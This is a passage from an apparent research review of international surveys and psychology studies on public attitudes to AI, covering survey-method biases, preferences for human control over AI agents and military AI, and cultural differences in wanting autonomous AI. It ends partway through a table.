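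How far an online survey overstates optimism depends on how many people it misses and how different they are:

overstatement = share of people offline × (optimism online − optimism offline)

In Central and Western Africa, 27% of people had used the internet in the month before the 2021 poll. An online survey there would have missed the other 73% and, given the 16-point gap in optimism between people with and without internet access, overstated optimism by about 12 points. That estimate is probably too high for Nigeria in 2025. More Nigerians are online now, and the 16-point gap exists partly because people with internet access are more likely to live in optimistic countries such as South Korea.

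Leaving out offline people explains perhaps a third of Nigeria's 32-point difference. The rest could come from people who are online but would never join a panel. In the Google survey, 88% of Nigerian respondents had used an AI tool in the past year, and across all countries users were 40 points more excited than non-users. Pew found that only 61% of Nigerians had heard anything about AI, and only 17% had heard a lot. If everyone who had heard of AI had also used it, the panel's larger share of users would raise excitement by about 11 points. If only those who had heard a lot had used it, the increase would be about 28 points. The true figure should lie between the two if the 40-point difference also holds for Nigerians who are not on panels. Unrepresentative panels could account for most of the difference that the question format doesn't explain.

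Poland doesn't fit this explanation well. Pew surveyed Poles by telephone and 87% of them had heard of AI, yet there is still an 18-point difference. It would disappear only if nearly nine in ten of the ambivalent respondents leaned towards excitement.

The use of interviewers is unlikely to explain why Brazil and Nigeria score lower on excitement in Pew's survey. Pew's respondents in these countries spoke to a person, while panel members filled in a form on a screen. People are usually more agreeable with an interviewer, so this should have raised excitement in Pew's survey.

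### Habits of agreeing

If the habit of agreeing with statements is more common in Indonesia than in the United States, it widens the gap in the Ipsos Monitor.

A survey that asks about both hope and worry allows a rough estimate of how much a habit of giving high answers affects the results. In the Melbourne study, excitement was 23 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, and worry was 8 points lower. The habit would raise both. If it adds the same number of points to each, and real optimism raises excitement by as much as it lowers worry, then optimism accounts for 15.5 points of the gap in excitement and the habit for 7.5. Both assumptions are crude, but the habit could explain the whole gap only if worry were also much higher in emerging economies.

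Response style probably inflates the differences in agree-disagree surveys by several points without creating them. The Google survey also supports this conclusion, because it used a forced choice and still put Nigerians far ahead of Americans.

On commercial panels, careless answers can look like agreement. In an extreme American example from Roser, 20% of adults under 30 on an opt-in panel agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% on Pew's random panel. Few young Americans are offline, so poor coverage can't be the main reason for the difference. If the entire difference came from people who agree with whatever appears, they would make up about 18% of the opt-in sample. If half of the other respondents sincerely agreed with a statement, these people would raise total agreement from 50% to 59%. It would be wrong to assume that every panel has this problem to the same degree,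 because nobody has published a comparable test for AI questions in Indonesia or Nigeria, and Canadian panel members were no more excited about AI than Americans from a random panel.

### Whether the question measures the same thing

Even careful and honest answers may not be comparable. Researchers who test measurement invariance usually work with a set of several questions about one attitude. For each question, they fit an equation of this form in each country:

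answer = a + b × attitude + error

Here *b* is how much the answer changes with the attitude, and *a* is the typical answer of someone whose attitude is at zero on the scale. If *b* is the same in two countries (metric invariance), researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as income. To compare the countries' average attitudes, they also need *a* to be the same (scalar invariance), which is harder to achieve.

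A small difference in *a* can produce a large gap in percentages. Two countries with identical attitudes might average 3.0 and 3.5 on a five-point scale because the question sounds milder in the second country's translation. If the answers in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone above 3.5 counts as excited, the wording alone produces a 19-point gap, with 31% excited in the first country and 50% in the second.

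Pew's headline result and the World Risk Poll's each rest on a single question, so neither can be tested this way. A rougher check on *b* is whether the answers relate to other opinions in the same way everywhere. Poushter and colleagues found that people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than the mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. The difference was statistically significant in all 15 high-income countries where Pew could make the comparison, but in only four of the nine middle-income ones. It was not significant in India, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey or South Africa. The first four are also among the few countries where Pew found no significant age difference in concern.

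In all these countries, at least a quarter of adults had heard nothing about AI, so the answers there may reflect settled opinions less than they do in Germany or Canada. Other explanations don't cast doubt on the answers. In India, for example, almost everyone trusts the country to regulate AI, which leaves little room for excited and concerned people to differ. Still, this is a reason to be more careful with Pew's figures for Nigeria or India than with those for Sweden. It also doesn't show whether *a* differs, which would matter more for a ranking.

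### Translation and timing

Bad translation could raise or lower a country's results, and Pew's published results don't show by how much. Comparing Argentina and Spain, which share a language, suggests that translation isn't the main problem. Argentines were more excited than Spaniards in the Google survey but slightly less excited in Pew's. Regional usage or separate translators might explain a little of this reversal, but it looks more like a difference between the samples.

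Timing explains even less of the gap between Indonesia and the United States. Pew surveyed most countries about a year before the 2026 Ipsos Monitor, but American opinion hardly moved in between. Roser reports that 52% of Americans were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited in June 2026, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier. Where opinion changed, it probably became more negative, since Lippert reports growing concern in some countries in Pew's 2026 survey. That would make Pew's earlier results more positive than those from Ipsos, but for Indonesia they are less positive.

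The date matters much more for the World Risk Poll. In the Melbourne study, the share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI halved between 2022 and the end of 2024, so Japan's high score in the 2021 poll may be out of date.

### People who have not heard of AI

In Kenya, 49% of adults told Pew that they had heard nothing about AI, but only 10% gave no answer when Pew asked how it made them feel. So at least 39% of Kenyan adults expressed a feeling about something they said they had never heard of. In Indonesia, the figure is at least 38%. Many of these people probably knew only Pew's one-sentence description of AI when they answered.

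People who had heard nothing about AI may have pulled excitement down, since someone who has just learned that AI exists has little reason to be excited about it. If none of the Indonesians or Americans who had heard nothing about AI, or who didn't say, were mainly excited, the excited would make up 26% of the remaining Indonesians and 11% of the remaining Americans. Excluding everyone unfamiliar with AI could thus widen Pew's 4-point gap to 15 points at most, though the real effect is probably smaller.

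Other people give no answer, as a quarter of Indians did. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation results, 15% of people without internet access answered "don't know" or refused, compared with 5% of people with access. Among people who took a side, those without access were more likely to expect harm. This suggests that online surveys miss some real pessimism as well as some people with no view.

The online panel may be the better guide to how Indonesians will respond to AI once most of them have used it. Pew's sample is better for describing what the Indonesian public thinks today, provided that one doesn't treat a guess given to an interviewer as an opinion.

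### The country pattern in random samples

In Pew's 2025 survey, the median share of people who were mainly excited about AI was 16% in the nine middle-income countries and between 15% and 16% in the 16 high-income ones, which doesn't support the broad claim that poorer countries are more excited. Concern differed slightly more, with medians of 31% in the middle-income countries and 36% in the high-income ones, but leaving out people who gave no answer narrows that gap to 3 or 4 points.

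The difference in concern may have grown since then, given that Pew's 2026 survey found widespread concern in high-income countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also reports high worry in Western countries, a result that Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault. Saying that rich Western countries are more worried is safer than saying that poorer countries are more enthusiastic.

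The ranking of countries is also partly consistent across survey methods. Pew's estimates and the Google survey's results correlate at about 0.6 across the 12 countries in both, compared with 0.8 between the two online surveys. South Korea is near the top and North America near the bottom whether people answer online, by telephone or through a random panel. South Koreans were also much more hopeful than Americans in the 2021 World Risk Poll.

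Most of Latin America's apparent enthusiasm for AI disappears in telephone and face-to-face surveys. Brazil is among the more concerned countries in Pew's survey, Argentina and Mexico are less excited than average, and in 2021 Latin Americans were slightly more likely to expect AI to harm than to help.

The evidence on Africa is mixed. In Pew's survey, Nigerians, Kenyans and South Africans were less concerned than people in the median country, though not keen, while the African results of the World Risk Poll are the most pessimistic in the world. The World Risk Poll's question was about machines that make their own decisions, and Pew's was about AI in daily life. Many Africans may welcome AI in daily life but fear machines that make their own decisions, though the four years between the surveys may also explain some of the difference.

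China remains the largest gap in the evidence. In 2021, 56% of people there expected AI mostly to help and 13% expected it mostly to harm, and Ipsos and the Melbourne researchers later found similar enthusiasm. But Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that Gallup itself surveyed China through opt-in web panels in 2023 and 2025. Unless Gallup changes its method, a new AI question in the World Risk Poll would not show what Chinese people outside such panels think.

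## Surveys and deliberations about control, delegation and AI autonomy

Far fewer multi-country surveys cover control over AI than optimism about it. When asked, most people want AI to check with a human before it does anything important, and they accept it less readily as it acts more independently. Differences between countries are harder to establish, because the broadest study has few participants in each country and the best-designed one covers only military AI in nine countries.

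### Trusting a chatbot and giving it authority

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises the Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions about AI every other month. The organisation held seven rounds in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants answer through a digital tool that uses AI and collects their reasons as well as their opinions.

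Of these participants, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. If both figures describe the same people, at least 21% held the first view but not the second.

Even the 37% may overstate how many people want to hand political decisions to AI. A voter could believe that a program would draw up a fairer budget than her parliament does, and still want the budget to come from people she can vote out. The question also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some may have agreed because they tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say.

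In the sixth round, 38% agreed, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes the result as steady in every round. This consistency makes a chance result unlikely, but any sampling bias would also repeat if each round recruited the same kind of people.

Participants also had little trust in the officials AI was compared with. Elected representatives and civil servants ranked near the bottom for trust, alongside social media platforms, while family doctors ranked at the top. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people are mainly favouring whatever responds to them reliably, rather than giving machines moral authority. This explanation resembles Flanders and Nungsari's "substitution pathway". A good test would be whether, within each country, the people who trust politicians least are the most likely to think AI could decide better.

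More participants trusted AI chatbots (55%) than trusted AI companies (about 34%).

### Who takes part in the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's participants probably use AI more than the global population does, although the project calls them a representative sample of the globe. Three quarters of employed participants said their employer expected them to use AI at least weekly, and 67% of all participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month. In Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, half of Kenyans and a third of Indians had heard nothing about AI.

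Figures from the sixth round, which had more than a thousand participants, give a rough idea of who takes part. Most used AI tools daily, with rates of 53% among people aged 18 to 35 and 42% among older people. The overall rate can exceed 50% only if more than 72% of the participants were 35 or younger. Daily use was 53% in cities and 38% in rural areas, so by the same reasoning at least 80% of them lived in cities. These estimates would be wrong if the organisation counted daily use differently for the subgroups, but otherwise the participants were much younger than the world's adults.

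If spread evenly across 70 countries, 6,000 participants would come to about 86 per country over the whole year, and a single round of a thousand to about 14. A random sample of 86 people has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way, so the Dialogues can't rank countries with any confidence. Comparing regions is more realistic. If five regions shared a round equally, each would have about 200 people, and a difference between two regions would have to be about 10 points to stand out from sampling error.

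### Agents that ask first

The sixth round was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a person, such as making bookings, transferring money or negotiating. The organisation asked how AI should behave when it handles money, suggests medical actions or organises family logistics. About eight in ten participants preferred a system that asks permission before acting, even if this made it slower.

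This is one of the better questions about control in any multi-country survey, because it asks people to weigh control against a drawback. People asked only whether human control matters have no reason to say no. However, the only drawback here was a delay, and the examples were serious. Someone who wants an agent to ask before it moves her savings may not care whether it asks before it books a table. Almost none of the participants had delegated payments to AI, so most were judging the delay without having experienced it.

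People can prefer an agent that asks first and still want to use agents a great deal. The participants wanted agents to explain their reasoning and make mistakes easy to undo, as people who expect to delegate would. Among those who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three quarters of participants thought it very important to get an automatic refund when AI causes a financial mistake. Nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held an agent's builders, rather than users or regulators, chiefly responsible for what it does.

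### Differences between regions

The Collective Intelligence Project reported that African and Middle Eastern participants trusted AI moderately and strongly wanted human oversight. This fits one explanation for the conflicting African results in Pew's survey and the World Risk Poll, which is that many Africans welcome AI in daily life but fear machines that decide for themselves.

However, regional differences in the desire for oversight can't be very large. If about eight in ten participants worldwide want agents to ask first, no region can be much more than 20 points above the average.

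Europeans leaned towards public institutions and regulation and had less confidence in technology companies. Participants in Asia had higher trust in AI companies and lower confidence in government. North Americans were divided between optimism about innovation and doubts about whether anyone would be held accountable.

The description of Asia deserves some caution. About one in three Asian participants generally trusted AI companies, but so did about 34% of participants across all regions and all of 2025. Either trust in the companies was unusually low elsewhere in the sixth round, or Asians are not distinctive in this respect. "Asia" also combines countries as different as India and Japan, where trust in AI differed by 48 points in the Melbourne study.

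### Companions and tutors

The Dialogues also covered personal relationships with AI. Among participants, 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but only 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would consider a romantic relationship with an AI themselves. One in five would rely on AI for emotional support even knowing that it isn't "genuine".

The Collective Intelligence Project also says that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. The closest figure it gives is that 36% have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That 36% would include anyone who felt understood by an AI, even if they were sure it wasn't conscious.

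Participants were much stricter about children's use of AI. While 81% saw AI as a valuable educational tool, 87% feared emotional dependency, and 73% supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to it. Parents were less strict than other adults, and were more likely to use AI companions themselves (55% versus 42%). Many people therefore want AI to have a narrower role in children's lives than in their own, which a single question about "the" relationship between humans and AI would miss.

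### Workshops in Nigeria, Japan and Germany

For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) held workshops of three and a half or six hours, whereas a survey answer takes a minute or two. Despite the similar name, this is a separate project. The workshops took place in July and August 2024 with 30 members of the public in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany, chosen to vary in gender, age and knowledge of AI.

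Participants learned the basics of generative AI and then worked in groups on its future in education, public services, or arts and culture. The researchers chose these subjects after an earlier study of 61 policymakers and advisers and 1,070 members of the public. Each group described a desirable future, considered its consequences and risks, listed the people and organisations involved, and proposed measures to achieve it. A group could decide that its desirable future didn't include generative AI.

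Such a workshop produces a list of conditions that society and the technology would have to meet before generative AI was worth having. A yes-or-no question can't reveal these conditions. For example, two people may both accept AI in a benefits office, but one may want an official to sign every decision while the other wants no official involved.

The format encourages participants to set conditions, though, because people who have spent an afternoon listing risks and measures are unlikely to conclude that AI needs no supervision, whatever they thought beforehand. The groups are also far too small for national comparisons, since one person is 4% of the Japanese group. Each workshop had a local host, so a contrast between Germany and Japan could come from the facilitators or the mix of participants.

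The workshops are useful for comparing countries mainly because they allow discussion of local circumstances. Hohendanner and colleagues cite research on African countries where cost and poor infrastructure are major obstacles to generative AI. Questionnaires about control tend to assume that respondents can already use the system and are deciding how much freedom to allow it. People who can't afford it or get a reliable connection may not want to discuss control first.

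### Fear that AI takes control

In June 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. Many respondents called scenarios in which AI "takes control" a major source of anxiety.

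The poll covered eight advanced economies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). The two groups differed on whether AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians.

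GZERO Media connects pessimism in advanced economies with worry about white-collar and entry-level jobs, and optimism in developing countries with hopes for economic growth and wider opportunities. These worries and hopes have little to do with whether humans stay in charge, so this ranking should not be read as a measure of how much people fear losing control. A Nigerian who expects AI to enrich the country may fear an AI takeover as much as a Canadian who expects to lose her job.

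People's views of AI's effect on society also differ from their own feelings about AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that Americans' feelings about AI in the same poll were still slightly more positive than negative, down from a strongly positive balance two years earlier.

"Taking control" is also vague. It might mean a superhuman system that nobody can switch off, or a bank's software refusing a loan when no employee can overrule it. The Global Dialogues questions on agents are clearer, but they concern systems that book and pay for things. Wishes about AI more capable than people remain much harder to compare across countries because hardly any studies ask about such systems, as Biały and colleagues found.

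### Which humans should have control

Keeping AI under human control leaves open which humans should control it. In the Public First poll, people most trusted models from their own country. Japan was the most trusted foreign source, followed closely by the United States, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Yet clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability. Over three quarters of respondents also thought it important that their data stay in their country.

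A preference for domestic AI is one kind of preference about control, but it could coexist with any view of AI autonomy. Someone might trust a national system to make decisions on its own but want a foreign one closely supervised. People also do not always act on such preferences. According to The Next Web, most respondents who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

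Support for regulating AI varies less across countries than optimism about it does. In the Melbourne study, majorities in almost all of the 47 countries thought AI needs regulation, and Gillespie and colleagues found that people expect it at both the national and the international level. Only 43% thought their country's current laws were adequate. People in countries that are enthusiastic about AI therefore generally want rules too, although their agreement that AI needs regulation shows very little about how strict they think the rules should be.

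### How much autonomy people accept in military AI

The most systematic multi-country evidence on AI autonomy concerns war. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on an online survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ipsos conducted the survey for the researchers in January 2026, after they had registered their hypotheses.

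Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much the AI did without a human.

| | AI supports a decision | Human in the loop | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
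| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests ways to attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In all nine countries, people rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones. Support for the lethal uses fell as the AI became more autonomous, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself had the least support in every country. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was especially wide in the European countries and narrower in China and Taiwan, where support was higher overall. China and Taiwan have very different governments and regard each other as military threats, so neither the political system nor a particular alliance easily explains the similarity.

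The autonomous weapon was rated lowest, but Britain was the only one of the nine countries where its average fell below the middle of the scale, and only just, at 3.89. This looks more permissive than the Global Dialogues, where most people wanted an agent to ask before spending money, but those participants could choose a system that asks, while Jungherr and colleagues had people rate each use separately. A respondent can call an autonomous defence system fairly appropriate and still prefer one controlled by a soldier. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues also described the weapon as defensive, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower.

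The six descriptions differ in more than autonomy. Only one of the three lethal uses has the AI kill without a human ordering the strike. Respondents may have objected to the AI acting alone, to the certainty that people would die, or to both. A better test would describe the same weapon twice and change only whether an operator approves each shot.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The association was positive even for the fully autonomous weapon. The measure of risk included unemployment, the manipulation of voters, losing control over people's lives and existential threats to humanity. The researchers suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does, or that high risk scores partly reflect a belief that AI is important.

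Response style is another possible explanation. Confidence in international rules also predicted more support, by the same amount as perceived risk, although the researchers had expected it to predict less. People who tend to choose high numbers would produce both unexpected results, because they would score high on risk, confidence and support. The statistical model includes perceived benefits, which should account for some of this tendency but not necessarily all of it. Whatever the explanation, how much people fear that AI will take control is a poor guide to how much autonomy they would allow a weapon.

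### Different attitudes or different reasoning

Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country. The variances that Jungherr and colleagues report imply that a typical country's average was about 0.28 points from the overall average, while individuals were typically about 1.25 points from their own country's average. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from a country 0.28 points above the overall average would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person from a country 0.28 points below it only about 62% of the time.

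National percentages can differ widely even when only 5% of the variation is between countries, because people within each country also disagree widely. In the earlier table from the Google survey, excitement ranged from 33% to 80%, yet only about 7% of the variation in it was between the 13 countries.

Some of the 5% may reflect differences in how people in each country understood the questions or used the scale, rather than real disagreement. The researchers tested measurement invariance and found that average scores are comparable across countries only when lethal and non-lethal uses are treated separately, but the 5% comes from all six uses combined.

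Support for military AI can differ between countries because their people hold different attitudes, or because the same attitude leads to different conclusions in different places. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived AI benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI. If people averaged 5 on perceived benefits in one country and 4 in another, the first country would be 0.45 points more supportive, even if people with identical beliefs gave the same answer in both countries.

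Adding people's attitudes, age, gender and education to the model reduced the variance between countries by 48%. About half of the national difference therefore reflects different mixes of people and attitudes, above all different beliefs about AI's benefits and about military force. But this explains one attitude with others, and it leaves open why people in some countries expect more good from AI than people in others.

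The other half could come from attitudes that the survey didn't measure, from translation, or from different reasoning. There is some direct evidence for the last of these. A model that let each attitude's effect vary by country predicted people's answers better than a model with the same effects everywhere, by more than three standard errors. Beliefs about AI's risks and about military force had similar effects in all nine countries, but the effects of trust in the major powers varied. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States were more supportive of it.

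The researchers looked at trust in three powers in nine countries and found six clear associations among the 27 combinations, where chance alone would produce one or two. They had not planned to examine each power separately, so a few of these associations could be accidental.

The effects are small, however. Complete distrust of Russia, compared with complete trust, was associated with about 0.3 points more support in Finland, Italy and Spain, which is less than the effect of one point on the benefits scale. Trust in China had no clear association with support anywhere, not even in Taiwan.

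## Psychological studies comparing cultures

Cultural psychologists attribute some of the national differences in attitudes to AI to different ideas of what a person is. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the study most directly about control and AI autonomy, compared Chinese, European American and African American participants. The Chinese participants cared somewhat less about controlling AI and were far more likely to want it to have autonomy. But the samples were small, and the researchers didn't test whether people who see themselves as connected to their surroundings are more likely to want autonomous AI.

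### Independent and interdependent models of the self

In the independent model of the self, a person is separate from other people and her physical surroundings. Her actions come from her own goals and feelings, and the environment is a background for her to act on. In the interdependent model, a person is connected to other people and things, and she acts well by sensing what a situation requires and adjusting to it. Earlier research found that the independent model was more common among European Americans and the interdependent model among Chinese people, while African Americans drew on both. These findings are averages, and some regions of China are more independent than others.

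The predictions about AI assume that it is part of a person's environment. People with an independent model think they should influence their environment, not be influenced by it, so they would probably want firm control over an AI that could steer them. People with an interdependent model are used to taking guidance from their surroundings and have less reason to object when some of it comes from an AI.

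Whether people want to connect with AI depends on how they see the boundary between themselves and the world around them. People who see a sharp boundary regard AI as a separate thing to use and see little point in bonding with it. For those who see the boundary as permeable, relationships with the things around them are an ordinary part of life and can include relationships with AI.

Ge and colleagues use the term "capacities to influence" for the qualities an AI needs to influence people, such as initiative, feelings or a visible presence. People who think influence belongs to people should want AI to have few of these qualities, while those who accept influence from their surroundings should be comfortable with more. The researchers therefore expected Chinese participants to care less about control and more about connection than European Americans, and to prefer an AI with greater capacities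 to influence, with African Americans falling in between.

People may not think of AI as part of the environment. *AI and Culture* (Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela, 2024) reviews related research and suggests that people in collectivist cultures may be more likely to see AI as an extension of the self, while individualists see it as something external. If so, the prediction about connection would still hold, but the one about control may not, because people usually expect to control an extension of themselves, as they control a hand. According to Esade's summary of the review, *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, people in collectivist cultures are also more willing to accept that something external is more powerful than they are. That is more consistent with a weaker wish for control, but it is a different idea from seeing AI as part of oneself.

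### The pilot with arrow pictures

Ge and colleagues first checked whether the three groups differ in how they see the self and the environment. They showed 373 people seven pictures, each with a person, an environment and an arrow running each way between them. The relative size of the arrows showed how strongly each influenced the other, ranging from a strong influence of the environment on the person (scored 1) to a strong influence of the person on the environment (scored 7). Participants chose the picture closest to their ideal.

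European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The Chinese average differed significantly from both American averages, which didn't differ significantly from each other. All three are within half a point of 4, the middle of the scale, with the American averages above it and the Chinese average below. Describing this as a contrast between two models of the self can make the difference sound much bigger than it is.

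### What the three groups wanted from AI

The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read a general description of AI and then one of six scenarios, chosen at random. The scenarios described future AI systems for managing a home, looking after people's well-being, supporting teamwork, teaching, protecting wildlife or detecting errors in a factory.

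Participants then rated how important it is for people to have control over what the AI does and a sense of connection with it, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important"). They also made nine choices between paired descriptions of an ideal AI, such as "has autonomy" or "has little autonomy". Ge and colleagues scored the two options 1 and 2, so an average of 1.28 means that 28% chose the second. The table converts all nine averages to percentages this way.

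| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI that has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| ... that is spontaneous when performing tasks | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| ... that has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| ... that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
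| ... that maintains a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| ... that takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| ... that has a tangible form, such as a body | 28% | 34% | 66% |
| ... that behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| ... that interacts with people on terms made by AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Chinese participants' average score for control is still well above the midpoint of 3, and Ge and colleagues interpret it as a desire for control. Most Chinese participants also wanted an AI with autonomy, so many of them must have wanted both. The two wishes are compatible if people keep the right to overrule the AI. Chinese participants were almost evenly divided on whether AI should set the terms of its dealings with people.

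Participants were describing an ideal AI, which presumably works well and does no harm. Someone who would give such a system autonomy might still want to monitor the ones she can buy closely. Some of the descriptions are also ambiguous. An AI that "behaves differently across situations" could be adaptable or unreliable, and the large gap on this item may partly reflect how participants interpreted it.

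### How large the differences are

For each outcome, Ge and colleagues report the effect size eta squared, which is the share of variation in answers that lies between the groups. It is .05 for control, .17 for connection and .33 for capacities to influence, which combine the nine two-option items. The .05 for control means that 95% of the variation in how much people valued control was among people in the same group.

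If answers follow a bell curve, these effect sizes mean that a randomly chosen European American would value control more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 65% of the time. The Chinese participant would value connection more about 79% of the time, and would want an AI with greater capacities to influence about 87% of the time. So the study is much stronger evidence that the groups want different kinds of AI than that they disagree about human control.

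Across all participants, valuing control and valuing connection were only weakly negatively correlated (r = −.24), so many people wanted both or neither.

Ge and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which splits a difference between groups into a part that runs through some intermediate attitude and a part that doesn't. The part that runs through, say, connection is the difference between the groups in how much they value connection, multiplied by how strongly valuing connection goes with wanting an AI with capacities to influence:

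indirect effect = (group difference in the intermediate attitude) × (effect of that attitude on the outcome)

Chinese participants scored about 1.27 standard deviations higher than European Americans on capacities to influence. Different views of control can account for .17 of this gap and different views of connection for .39, together a little under half. Neither accounts for the remaining .71.

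Even that figure overstates the support for the theory. One of the nine items is about whether AI should maintain a personal connection with people, so part of the path through connection only shows that people answered two similar questions similarly. The researchers also measured everything at one sitting, so they could not tell whether people value connection and therefore want an AI with feelings, or like the idea of an AI with feelings and conclude that connection matters.

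### Weaknesses of the comparison

The researchers recruited participants through online survey platforms. They recruited the Chinese participants, who were originally from various regions, in Beijing. Seventy percent of the Chinese participants were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The Chinese participants were also younger, averaging about 32 years old compared with 40, and placed themselves higher on their country's income ladder.

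The differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The gap in control between Chinese and European American participants shrank only from 0.49 to 0.44 points. The gap between Chinese and African American participants fell to 0.28, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.001 and so barely excludes zero. These adjustments can't account for unmeasured differences, and the researchers mention several possible ones, including the need to belong and the fear of being replaced at work.

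A third of the Chinese participants failed attention checks, compared with about one in ten European Americans. The researchers excluded them, but including them gave the same results. Some careless people may still have passed the checks, but carelessness can't explain the main pattern. If some of the remaining Chinese participants answered at random and the rest thought exactly like European Americans, 40% of the sample would have to be random to lower the importance of control from 4.21 to 3.72, because random answers on a five-point scale average 3. That would raise the importance of connection only to about 2.8, a full point below the actual Chinese average, and the share who want AI to have autonomy only to 37%. A habit of giving high answers can't explain the pattern either, because the Chinese participants rated control lower and connection higher.

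All the measures were new, and Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024) reports that the team's next step is to establish that they are reliable and valid. The Chinese questionnaire also required equivalents for abstract words such as "autonomy" and "spontaneity", which may sound more attractive in one language than in the other.

The six scenarios were all everyday situations, and none involved an AI that was more capable than people or whose mistakes could kill many people. Each of the three groups had only about 19 participants per scenario, so the researchers combined the scenarios. Chinese participants might have wanted much tighter control over an AI that manages their health than over one that counts endangered animals, but the samples were too small to show this.

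The most serious gap in the evidence for the theory is that the study links answers about the arrow pictures to answers about AI only through group averages, not among individuals. The pictures appeared only in the pilot, which had different participants, so nobody answered both sets of questions.

The group averages modestly support the idea that models of the self drive the preferences. On the arrow pictures, African Americans were about 32% of the way from European Americans to the Chinese, and their positions on the preferences were roughly similar, at 27% for control, 43% for connection and 27% for capacities to influence. But with only three groups, any other factor that puts them in the same order would fit as well.

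### Chatbots

There are still few direct studies of what people in different cultures want from AI, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Most related evidence is about how people feel towards chatbots and robots, particularly humanlike ones.

Research on chatbots partly agrees with the findings of Ge and colleagues. Psychologists asked 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. All three groups preferred the friend, but Chinese participants expected to enjoy the chatbot more than the stranger, while Americans expected the reverse. Participants also read about someone who had bonded with a conversation partner. Americans approved less when the partner was a chatbot rather than a person, but Chinese participants did not.

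Japanese participants expected to enjoy a chatbot more than Americans did, relative to a conversation with a person, but their approval dropped about as much as Americans' did when the partner was a chatbot. The researchers also predicted that chatbots, compared with human partners, would unnerve Americans more than Chinese or Japanese participants, but they found no clear difference between Americans and either group. About a third of the Chinese participants failed a comprehension check, much as in the study by Ge and colleagues, so the problem may be common on commercial panels.

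People in China and Japan were more inclined to see technology as humanlike, and this tendency statistically explained part of the difference in expected enjoyment. But as with the mediation analysis by Ge and colleagues, the direction of causation is uncertain, because people who enjoy talking to chatbots may come to see them as more human.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), almost 68% of users across several countries perceived a chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the more humanlike its users tended to find the chatbot, but the correlation of 0.52 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.127). Together, these figures imply that only about ten countries were compared, so the true correlation could be anything from slightly negative to very strong.

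### Robots that look or act like people

Three experiments in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) show that the familiar idea that the Japanese love robots and Americans fear them is too simple. In the first, Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with two robots that look little like people. The Japanese were more comfortable only with Nadine, a very humanlike robot, and that difference wasn't significant.

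The second experiment had 393 participants. Some saw a photograph of the woman on whom Nadine was modelled and read that she was a person. Others saw the same photograph and read that it showed a robot. The table gives average comfort on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, described as a person | 8.35 | 7.42 |
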